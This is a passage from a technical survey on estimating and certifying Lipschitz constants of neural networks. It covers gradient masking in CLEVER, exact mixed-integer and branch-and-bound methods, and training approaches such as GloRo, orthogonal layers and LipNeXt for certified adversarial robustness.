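Bounded ReLU, a proposed defence that caps each neuron's output, raised the average score for the least likely class on MNIST from 1.257 to 3.312. Weng and colleagues took this as evidence of greater robustness, but the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. A neuron above its cap has slope zero, so the defence may have left the steep regions in place and only made sampling less likely to find them.

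### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give little help in finding its adversarial examples. Goodfellow's staircase is an extreme case. If its ramps fill only 10⁻¹⁰ of each step and the images have 784 pixels, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the 512,000 sampled images has a pixel on a ramp. If none does, every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER returns its maximum score. Yet the steep ramps raise the true Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to 10¹⁰.

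Goodfellow also points out that ordinary rounding can mask gradients. If a sigmoid neuron saturates, for example, the computer may round its slope to exactly zero. He accepts that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is masking the gradients and removes it. But he worries that CLEVER doesn't detect masking, so a high score could mean either a robust network or a failed estimate.

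Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its inputs. A designer who has placed a staircase h in front of a network knows that h(x) is close to x, so CLEVER can skip the staircase's derivative and use the gradient of the network behind it, evaluated at h(x). This substitution, called backward pass differentiable approximation, comes from research on attacks.

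They tested it on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. Average scores were 19% to 28% lower than the original network's, so the masking no longer inflated them.

The experiment shows that a designer can work around a mask, but only one that is already known. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes how hard masking is to detect. Researchers who suspect it usually have to design a stronger attack for that network. The same paper treats masking as a matter of degree, so a network can be affected without containing an obvious staircase.

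Weng and colleagues also say that Goodfellow's concern applies when gradients come from finite differences, and that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails". The staircase with ramps is a counterexample, because backpropagation correctly returns its gradient, which is zero at almost every point.

The substitution also changes which classifier the score describes. Reducing a pixel to 3 bits sets values from 0 through 31 to 0 and values from 32 through 63 to 32. Changing an input pixel from 31 to 32 therefore changes the value that the network receives after the transformation by 32. Even an exact Lipschitz constant for the network alone would not give a certified radius for the complete classifier.

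Goodfellow's counterexample shows that sampled gradients alone cannot prove an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the reply does not refute this. Because the counterexample is artificial, it does not show how often CLEVER fails on trained networks.

The reply also introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. Let γ be the lead, b the length of its gradient at the input, and A an upper bound on the spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives over the ball. The lead at distance r is then at least γ − br − ½Ar², which stays positive for r below

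(−b + √(b² + 2Aγ)) / A.

This formula gives a valid ℓ2 certificate within the ball if A is a proven bound. Weng and colleagues estimate A by sampling, so the result has the same weakness as the original score. On a CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the rival class was the runner-up. They count this as an improvement, but a higher estimate may be less safe.

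### What sampling can support

Sampled gradients give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and using gradient ascent to find steeper points can raise these bounds. Luo and colleagues use such a search to check the constants they derive for activation functions.

A lower bound can show that a claimed upper bound is false. For example, one point on the ramp with slope 1 is enough to disprove LipSDP-Network's value of 0. It also limits how loose a valid upper bound can be, as in the tests of LiPopt and GeoLIP. If the two bounds are far apart, the cause could be a loose upper bound or a poor search.

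Sampling can also support statements about most of a region. If n independent random points have gradient norms of at most K, then with confidence 1 − η, the norm exceeds the largest sampled value on at most a fraction ε of the region, where

(1 − ε)ⁿ = η.

For 512,000 points and 99.9% confidence, ε is about 0.0000135. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) uses a more general version, called scenario optimization, to analyse neural networks.

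Such a guarantee does not rule out adversarial examples, because an attacker can search for the exceptions. In a 784-dimensional ball of radius 5 around the image, the points within 4.5 of the image fill only 10⁻³⁶ of the volume, so the gradient could be far above K at all of them without violating the guarantee.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that assuming Lipschitz continuity can remove the exceptional fraction, leaving only the confidence level. Bounding a Lipschitz constant this way would require a limit on how fast the gradient changes between samples. A ReLU network has no such limit because its gradient jumps at kinks.

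Other work gives probabilities that the estimated constant itself is valid. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds the largest sampled slope up to the next value on a fixed grid. If the true constant is 10 and the grid contains 8 and 16, a single pair of points with slope above 8 gives the valid bound 16. For any Lipschitz function, with probability 1, the estimate becomes valid after finitely many random samples. But the number of samples needed depends on how rare the steep pairs are, which the user does not know.

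*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that n samples fail to reach accuracy δ by

3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where d is the number of inputs and κ depends on d. Halving δ requires 2^(2d−1) times as many samples for the same guarantee. That is a factor of about 500,000 for ten inputs and 10⁴⁷¹ for 784.

Recent statistical work has not removed this obstacle. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that no upper bound on the constant is possible unless the sample includes every point. It instead constructs a lower confidence bound and suggests relaxing the confidence level to make overestimates more likely. But a certificate needs a limit on how often the value is too low, and a lower confidence bound limits only how often it is too high. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value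 theory* (2025) uses the idea behind CLEVER to estimate a network's largest approximation error, which is also an estimate of an endpoint.

Several newer verifiers assess how likely a failure is under random noise. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound to decide whether a classifier keeps a required margin with at least a stated probability under Gaussian noise. It estimates some probabilities by sampling, and reports confidence above 99.99% for nearly all its test problems. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. Neither result rules out a rare adversarial example.

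*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to tighten the bounds from linear bound propagation. It replaces the proven ranges of neurons with narrower ranges based on statistical tolerance limits. The paper presents the results as sound at a stated confidence level. But a standard tolerance limit covers only a chosen share of the sampled distribution, so an attacker might still find an input that pushes a neuron outside its range.

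Randomized smoothing, one of the methods in that paper's comparison, does give a radius that holds against every perturbation within it, with an explicit failure probability. It replaces the classifier with a new one that predicts the class the original chooses most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If p(x) is the probability of that class and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original network. The certified radius is therefore σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p > ½ is a proven lower bound on p(x). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58.

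Sampling is sufficient in randomized smoothing because it only has to estimate a probability at one input, while the Lipschitz bound comes from a theorem. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

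## Exact computation with mixed-integer programming, and the errors it reveals

For small ReLU networks, solvers can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly. When a sampled lower bound and a proven upper bound are far apart, the exact value shows how inaccurate each one is.

In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis introduced LipMIP, the first method to compute exact Lipschitz constants in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It turns the search for the largest gradient into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

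### Gates and gradients as linear constraints

LipMIP describes both the forward pass, which computes the network's output from its input, and backpropagation, which computes the gradient from the output back to the input. The linear layers already have the form a mixed-integer program requires, so only the gates and the products involving gates need translating.

Suppose the value z entering a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. A binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, stands for the neuron's gate, and these constraints tie it to z:

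l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

The constraints reduce to 0 ≤ z ≤ u when a = 1 and to l ≤ z ≤ 0 when a = 0, so a can take either value when z = 0.

Both computations multiply by gates. In the forward pass the neuron outputs a·z, and backpropagation multiplies an entry of the gradient by a. A product of two variables is not linear, but if x lies between l and u, four linear inequalities force y to equal a·x:

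x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a.

For example, let x lie between −3 and 5. With a = 1, the first line becomes y = x, and the second only repeats the range of x. With a = 0, the second line becomes y = 0, and the first becomes x − 5 ≤ 0 ≤ x + 3, which always holds.

The ranges l and u must be proven, because if a range is too narrow, the constraints exclude values that really occur and the result may be too low. A range that is too wide leaves the result exact but slows the solver. Jordan and Dimakis compute the ranges with interval arithmetic, which for the gradient's entries is the same calculation as Fast-Lip. Finite ranges require a bounded region, so LipMIP computes only local constants. When a range shows that a neuron is stable, its gate becomes a fixed number and needs no binary variable.

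The gate constraints printed in the LipMIP paper's appendix are wrong. For a neuron whose input z is bounded by l = −1 and u = 3, they allow the gate to be open only when z is between 0 and 1, and closed only when z = −1. A program with these constraints could miss the point where the network is steepest. The published results show no sign that the code has this error, since the lower bounds found by sampling average well below LipMIP's values.

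To compute the ℓ∞ constant of a single score, the solver maximizes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each entry that could have either sign needs another binary variable, so an MNIST network can need up to 784 of these variables in addition to those for its gates.

For the ramp with x between −1 and 2, the gate constraints are

−(1 − a₁) ≤ x ≤ 2a₁ and −2(1 − a₂) ≤ x − 1 ≤ a₂,

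and the slope is a₁ − a₂. The second gate can open only if x ≥ 1, which forces the first gate open too. The largest absolute slope is therefore 1, reached for x between 0 and 1.

LipMIP can also bound several score differences in one program. In a test with 100 classes, a joint program took 6.2 seconds on average, compared with 97.7 seconds for separate programs, but returned a value almost five times larger. In the paper's formula, the result from the separate programs is the smallest constant over the rival classes, while the result from the joint program is the largest. The joint program's value may be larger for this reason, rather than because it is less accurate.

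Exact robustness verifiers already used the constraints for the forward pass. They determine directly whether any input in a region changes the prediction, so for a single input they give a stronger answer with a smaller program. Jordan and Dimakis point out that the advantage of a Lipschitz constant is that one value supports claims about a large set of inputs.

### When two kinks coincide

LipMIP can overestimate the Lipschitz constant when several neurons switch at the same input. Its constraints, like Chen and colleagues' conditions, allow both gates of the split identity to be open at x = 0, so it returns 2 instead of 1.

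Moving one kink fixes this. In the network

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.1),

no input opens both gates, so the program returns the exact value 1.

Jordan and Dimakis exclude such coincidences with a condition they call general position. For any k neurons, the set of inputs where all of them receive exactly zero must have k fewer dimensions than the input space. With one input, no two neurons may switch at the same point. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a line that may bend, and no three of these lines may pass through the same point, though two may cross.

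The theorem that almost every network is in general position relies on adjusting the biases. A network without biases that has more neurons than inputs is never in general position, because every neuron receives zero at the origin. At that point the program can set all gates freely, so for any region containing the origin, LipMIP returns the gate maximum, which may exceed the exact constant.

### Stopping the solver early

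A mixed-integer solver begins by letting each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is easy to solve and whose optimum is never below the true maximum. Jordan and Dimakis call this linear program LipLP.

For the network with the moved kink, the slope is a₁ + a₂. With x between −0.5 and 0.5, the second neuron's value ranges from −0.6 to 0.4. At x = 0 the relaxed constraints permit a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 5/6, so LipLP gives 1.83. The solver then splits on the gate a₂. Setting a₂ = 0 limits the slope to 1. Setting a₂ = 1 forces x ≤ −0.1, which limits a₁ to 0.8 and the slope to 1.8. Splitting this second case on a₁ rules out a₁ = 1 and leaves a slope of 1, the exact value.

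As with other branch-and-bound methods, the solver can stop at any time and report the largest bound among the unfinished cases. Its gap is the relative difference between this bound and the largest gradient norm found so far. Jordan and Dimakis measured what different stopping rules give up, as average error against the exact constant:

| Stopping rule | Random networks | Trained on synthetic data |
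|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation only | +462% (0.02 s) | +390% (0.03 s) |
| Gap of at most 100% | +92% (133 s) | +70% (15 s) |
| Gap of at most 10% | +9.4% (356 s) | +8.8% (51 s) |
| No gap | exact (363 s) | exact (60 s) |

Computing a bound within a factor of two took about a quarter to a third of the full running time, while a bound within 10% took nearly all of it.

### LipBaB and later exact methods

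Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, compute exact constants by dividing the input region into pieces. Their method works as follows:

1. Find each neuron's range over the region and mark the neurons whose gates are uncertain.
2. Bound every entry of the Jacobian with interval arithmetic, and take the norm of the matrix of largest absolute values.
3. Take the piece with the largest bound and split it where an uncertain neuron switches.
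4. Use linear programs to discard empty pieces and to find other gates that the split has decided.
5. Repeat until the piece with the largest bound has no uncertain gates. The network is linear there, so the bound is exact.

LipBaB works for every ℓp norm, including ℓ2, because its last step needs only the norm of a single matrix. It also computes global constants if all gates start as uncertain. Its fourth step removes combinations of gates that no input produces, which the branch and bound of Shi and colleagues can keep.

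In exact arithmetic, LipBaB would return 1 for the split identity, since x and −x cannot both be positive. Numerical solvers enforce inequalities like x > 0 only up to a tolerance, here 10⁻⁷. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that in rare cases the solver may accept an impossible gate pattern, which can make the reported value too large.

The largest network in their tests had 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, with every input between 0 and 0.1. The initial ℓ2 bound was 139.8. After 19 seconds the method had proved a bound of 30.7, within a factor of two of the true constant, and after 79 seconds it reached the exact value, 19.5.

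*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB to all piecewise linear networks, including those with max pooling, MaxMin or GroupSort. For MaxMin, it splits the region according to which of two values is larger. On the four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper, it reproduced the published constants to more than 10 decimal places.

The size of the region strongly affects the running time. For a MaxMin network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, trained to predict wine quality from 11 measurements, Splittgerber reports:

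| Range of each input | Exact ℓ2 constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

For a ReLU network of the same size, the global computation had not finished after 12 hours. Sampling gradients first gives the search a starting lower bound. On a smaller network trained on wine data, this greatly reduced the number of stored pieces, but not the number of steps.

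Two other papers compute bounds and give ways to tell whether they are exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound with a semidefinite program, then use its dual to check whether the bound is exact. The program becomes intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they also construct a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses mixed-integer programs with quadratic constraints to compute lower and upper bounds, and gives conditions under which these bounds are exact.

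### How the estimators scored in 2020

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods in ℓ∞. One set of networks distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They evaluated these over balls of radius 0.1. The other set had 10 inputs and was trained on synthetic data, and they evaluated it over the whole cube of inputs between 0 and 1. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for the MNIST networks and 39 seconds for the others. The table gives average errors relative to the exact constant:

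| Method | MNIST, small balls | Synthetic data, whole cube |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP-Network | +114% | +39% |
| Greedy SeqLip | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | +213% | +997% |

An estimate 37% below the true Lipschitz constant gives a radius about 1.6 times the one the true constant justifies. CLEVER's errors on the MNIST networks are therefore large enough to matter for a certificate.

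LipLP and Fast-Lip were the most accurate upper bounds on the small balls but were among the three loosest on the cube. They depend on neuron ranges, which determine the states of many gates in a small ball but few in a large region. LipSDP, SeqLip and the product bound don't depend on the region, so their values stay the same while the exact constant grows with it. The two experiments also used different networks and data, so the region may not explain the whole change. However, Shi and colleagues saw RecurJac loosen in the same way when they varied only the region.

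The methods that ignore the region are also at a disadvantage because Jordan and Dimakis computed those methods' constants in ℓ2 and multiplied by √d to convert them to ℓ∞, which adds error. For example, if 196 of the gradient's 784 entries equal 1 and the rest are 0, even an exact ℓ2 constant converts to twice the true ℓ∞ constant.

Another problem is that the LipSDP row shows results for LipSDP-Network, a variant that Pauli and colleagues proved invalid later that year. LipSDP-Neuron is valid and never gives a smaller value, so its average errors on these networks would have been at least 114% and 39%.

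In a separate ℓ1 test on MNIST networks, the reported error of LipSDP-Network was +16,147%. Most of this error comes from an unnecessary factor of √784 = 28, which Jordan and Dimakis again used to convert the ℓ2 constant to an ℓ1 constant. An ℓ2 constant is already a valid ℓ1 constant, because the ℓ2 norm of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 norm. Without this factor, the error would be about +480%. LipLP and Fast-Lip had identical average errors in all the ℓ1 tests, so solving the linear program did not improve the average bound.

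Exact values also reveal changes during training that loose estimates can hide. On networks with two inputs, the estimators' absolute errors grew during training. Penalizing the squared weights gave a larger exact constant than training without any penalty, although such a penalty might be expected to make a network smoother. Adversarial training gave the smallest constant in that experiment.

### A newer comparison in ℓ2

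Splittgerber's tests compare global ℓ2 constants, so they don't require converting between norms or comparing local values with global ones. Each network predicts abalone age, wine quality or rental bike use. The starred values come from LipSDP-Network, so they are not proven bounds. The other ReLU value comes from LipSDP-Neuron, and the MaxMin values from the extension by Pauli, Havens and colleagues.

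| Data and hidden layers | Activation | Product | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22* | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, 24 and 24 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 377 s |
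| Bikes, 20, 16 and 8 | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895* | 10,802 | 10.9 h |

The product bound is between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact constant. The valid LipSDP bounds are within 11% of the exact constant on the three wine networks, but almost twice the exact constant on the abalone network with MaxMin.

On the bike network, LipSDP-Network gave a little over half the exact constant, so radii certified with it would be almost twice as large as justified. On the smaller wine network with ReLU, it returned 1.30, but the exact constant is 1.74. Splittgerber calls the wine value implausible, and Pauli and colleagues' counterexample explains how such values can arise. Sampling for 2.65 seconds was enough to detect the error on the wine network, because it found a gradient of norm 1.677, which is above 1.30.

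## Training a network so that its Lipschitz bound is tight

Most networks trained in the ordinary way have a large Lipschitz constant, so even its exact value would certify only a small radius. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2. Moving the image by about 0.07 in ℓ2 reduces the margin to zero. The margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 10.2/0.07 ≈ 146, and no valid method can certify a radius above 0.07 for this image.

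Accuracy under attack sets a similar limit for a whole test set. Leino and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 85.7%. At ℓ2 radius 36/255, the network withstood an attack on only 31.9% of images, and the product bound certified none.

A tighter bound could help more on MNIST. At radius 0.3, a standard network withstood the attack on 96.9% of images, while the product bound again certified none. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the sources of this gap for an ordinary MNIST network. Replacing their Lipschitz bound with the largest gradient they could find anywhere would enlarge the radius 39.9 times. Searching only near each image would enlarge it by a further factor of 1.13, and the nearest adversarial example they found was another 1.82 times further away. Since a search can only underestimate a Lipschitz constant, the first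 two factors together overstate the gain from using exact constants.

To certify larger radii, training has to increase the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant.

### Adding the certificate to the training loss

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced, adds √2·c·L to every score except that of the correct class before computing the loss. Here c is a radius the user chooses and L is the network's current Lipschitz bound. The loss is then low only if the correct class would still have the highest score after any input change within that radius.

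Suppose the correct class scores 5 and its only rival scores 3, with L = 10 and c = 0.1. The rival's score becomes 4.41. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, now gives the correct class 64% instead of 88%. Training can raise that probability by widening the margin or lowering L.

The method updates L at every training step with one step of power iteration per layer, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. The resulting estimates may be too low, but this is harmless if a proven bound replaces them before certification.

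GloRo, from Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the predicted class, within the chosen radius. The network certifies an input exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score. Since the extra class is never the correct label, ordinary training penalizes the network for predicting it.

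Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo differ in how they treat classes that score far below the top class. Suppose the scores are 5, 4 and 0, and certification requires a lead of 1.5. Lipschitz-margin training raises the two lower scores to 5.5 and 1.5, so it also penalizes the third class, which already trails by more than 1.5. GloRo keeps the original scores and adds a new score of 5.5.

Leino and colleagues report these percentages for standard training and for GloRo:

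| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Clean, standard | Clean, GloRo | Certified, GloRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 22.4 |

They also prove that a global constant can, in principle, certify as much as local ones. If local constants certify a two-class classifier at radius ε on a finite set of inputs, then any two of those inputs with different classes are more than 2ε apart. A new classifier can therefore assign every point in space the class of the nearest input in the set. Its score is the distance to the resulting decision boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and every input in the set lies more than ε from the boundary, so the global constant certifies them all at radius ε.

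The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a function or that the function classifies new images well. A network that computes the function could also have a loose product bound.

### Why the product bound becomes tighter during training

Leino and colleagues measured how tight the product bound was after GloRo training by searching for inputs where the network's output changes steeply. On MNIST, the bound was 2.3 and they found that the true constant was at least 1.9, or 83% of the bound. The corresponding figures were 15.8 and 11.0 (70%) on CIFAR-10, and 12.5 and 5.9 (47%) on TinyImageNet.

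GloRo training also lowered the true constant. The local constants found by search for the standard CIFAR-10 network averaged 96.2, about six times the proven bound for the GloRo network. On CIFAR-10, replacing the product bound with the search result would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, so a tighter global bound could add at most about six percentage points.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* explains the tightening with a theorem about linear networks. Suppose several square matrices multiply to the identity, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound, which is the product of the matrices' norms, equals 1 if and only if each matrix stretches all directions equally.

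A network with many weights can compute the same function with many different values of those weights, and a penalty on the product bound favours values that give smaller norms. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the norms but not the function. On an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, choosing these numbers well lowered the product bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds, without retraining. ECLipsE gave a tighter bound of 17.9 but took almost five minutes.

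The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks in general. For example, the network ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) always outputs 0, although its product bound is a million. The evidence for nonlinear networks is empirical and includes measurements by Leino's group.

The paper's own training method adds the product bound to the loss. The weight of this penalty rises while the product exceeds a target and falls once the product is below it. The paper also replaces ReLU with an activation that turns each value z into the pair (cos z, sin z). Their slopes are −sin z and cos z, whose squares add to 1, so the activation never shortens a small change. On MNIST, the penalty and this activation together had the lowest training loss at seven of ten targets between 10 and 100. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the lower training loss made little difference to test accuracy.

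Training with LipSDP's tighter bound is harder because adjusting the weights and multipliers together makes the problem nonconvex. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* changes variables to make the constraint convex, but the computation for each semidefinite step still grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For larger networks, it therefore splits the constraint into one per layer. The best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, so the overall bound is again the product bound.

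### Orthogonal layers

Another approach gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 from the start. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and training only has to produce large margins.

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. Multiplying by such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. If every weight matrix in a network is orthogonal, no linear layer stretches one direction more than another, so only the activation functions can loosen the product bound.

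Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain orthogonal weights:

- **A penalty** on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights towards orthogonality. They usually end up only close to it, so their norms still need a proven bound.
- **A formula** turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one. If A = θ − θᵀ, then (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) is always orthogonal. Training can change θ freely.
- **A modified optimizer** starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step.

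For a circular convolution, applying the formula to the small matrix at each frequency makes the whole layer orthogonal. This requires Fourier transforms in every pass.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the image, and flips its sign if the weight is −1. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and combines channels with orthogonal matrices, which a modified optimizer keeps orthogonal.

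Each rotation is the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. For small A, Hu and colleagues approximate it by P = I + A + ½A². Then PᵀP = I + ¼A⁴, and A⁴ has no negative eigenvalues, so the error can only raise singular values above 1. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

They also train in low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant then depends on rounding throughout the program. Computing an upper bound on the norms of the final weights, for example by Gram iteration, would reveal any drift in the weights but not rounding errors that occur when the network runs.

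### A layer derived from the LipSDP inequality

The slope inequality behind LipSDP can also be used to design a layer. In 2023, Araujo and co-authors introduced SLL, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer:

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

Here T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries tₖ, large enough that T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, setting each tₖ to the sum of the absolute values in row k of WᵀW is enough.

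To see that this layer has a constant of at most 1, let u be the change in its input. The values entering the ReLUs change by p = Wᵀu, and the values leaving them change by some q. The layer's output changes by u − 2WT⁻¹q, whose squared length is

‖u‖² − 4pᵀT⁻¹q + 4qᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹q.

Replacing WᵀW with T can only increase the last term, which then becomes 4qᵀT⁻¹q. The squared length is therefore at most

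‖u‖² − 4 Σₖ qₖ(pₖ − qₖ)/tₖ.

By the slope inequality, qₖ(pₖ − qₖ) is never negative for a ReLU. The output change is therefore never longer than u.

With a single neuron and T equal to ‖w‖², the layer is

x − 2w · ReLU(w·x + b)/‖w‖².

The layer leaves x unchanged if the gate is closed and reflects it across the plane where w·x + b = 0 if the gate is open, so it folds space along that plane. Both cases preserve the length of a small change in x, so the Jacobian of a stack of such layers is orthogonal away from the folds. The stack's true Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1, which equals its product bound.

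With several neurons, T may be larger than WᵀW, and the layer then shrinks some changes in its input. Hu and colleagues note that in experiments, SLL and related layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is only slightly loose.

### The absolute value and norm-preserving activations

In 2018, Huster, Chiang and Chadha objected to limiting the norm of each layer. ReLU networks restricted in this way cannot represent some simple functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as the absolute value.

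A ReLU network without skip connections cannot compute |x| if each of its weight matrices has norm at most 1. The slope of |x| has size 1 everywhere except at 0, so no layer could shrink the gradient. A ReLU that outputs zero shrinks any gradient that reaches it, so every neuron the gradient reaches would have to stay active for both positive and negative x. The network would then be linear, and its slope could not change from −1 to 1.

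The usual construction of |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a product bound of 2, and no other ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes |x| has a lower one. Scaling it down to meet a limit of 1 gives ½|x|, which halves the margins and the certified radii.

MaxMin removes this obstacle because sorting two numbers does not change the length of the vector they form. To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x, −x)/√2. MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output layer takes the difference and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

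Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that networks with limited layer norms and GroupSort activations can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof limits the layers' ℓ∞ norms and does not immediately extend to ℓ2 norms.

Skip connections also remove the obstacle for ReLU. The folding layer with w = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every single-output function with that constant on a closed, bounded region. The question remains open for functions with several outputs.

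The choice of activation also affects results in practice. Leino and colleagues found that MaxMin gave substantially higher certified accuracy than ReLU. In the experiments with a penalty on the product bound, training loss at the strictest target was six times as high with ReLU as with the sine and cosine activation.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. Combined with rotations, this can reproduce MaxMin. Rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back puts the larger value first.

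### Certified accuracy in 2026

*LipNeXt* reports the following ℓ2 results, in percent. "Generated" means the training set also included synthetic images from a diffusion model. BRONet is a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions. AOL rescales the columns of each weight matrix to keep the matrix's norm at most 1.

| Dataset and network | Weights | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
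|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 136M | none | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68M | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64M | none | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256M | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256M | generated | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512M | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
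| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 256M | none | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 512M | generated | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet, LipNeXt | 256M | none | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

At radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy has risen from GloRo's 58.4% in 2021 to 73.2% without extra data and 81.7% with it. *LipNeXt* does not fully separate the effects of size and architecture, but its 64-million-weight version already beats BRONet at all three radii.

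For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-weight network for each radius, without generated images. At radius 36/255, clean accuracy was 57.0% and certified accuracy was 41.2%. At radius 1, they were 41.0% and 22.4%. Among the earlier methods in their comparison that used no generated images, the best certified accuracy was 37.6% at the smaller radius and 14.2% at the larger. BRONet, trained with generated images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy at the smaller radius with 86 million weights.

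Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### The trade-off with clean accuracy

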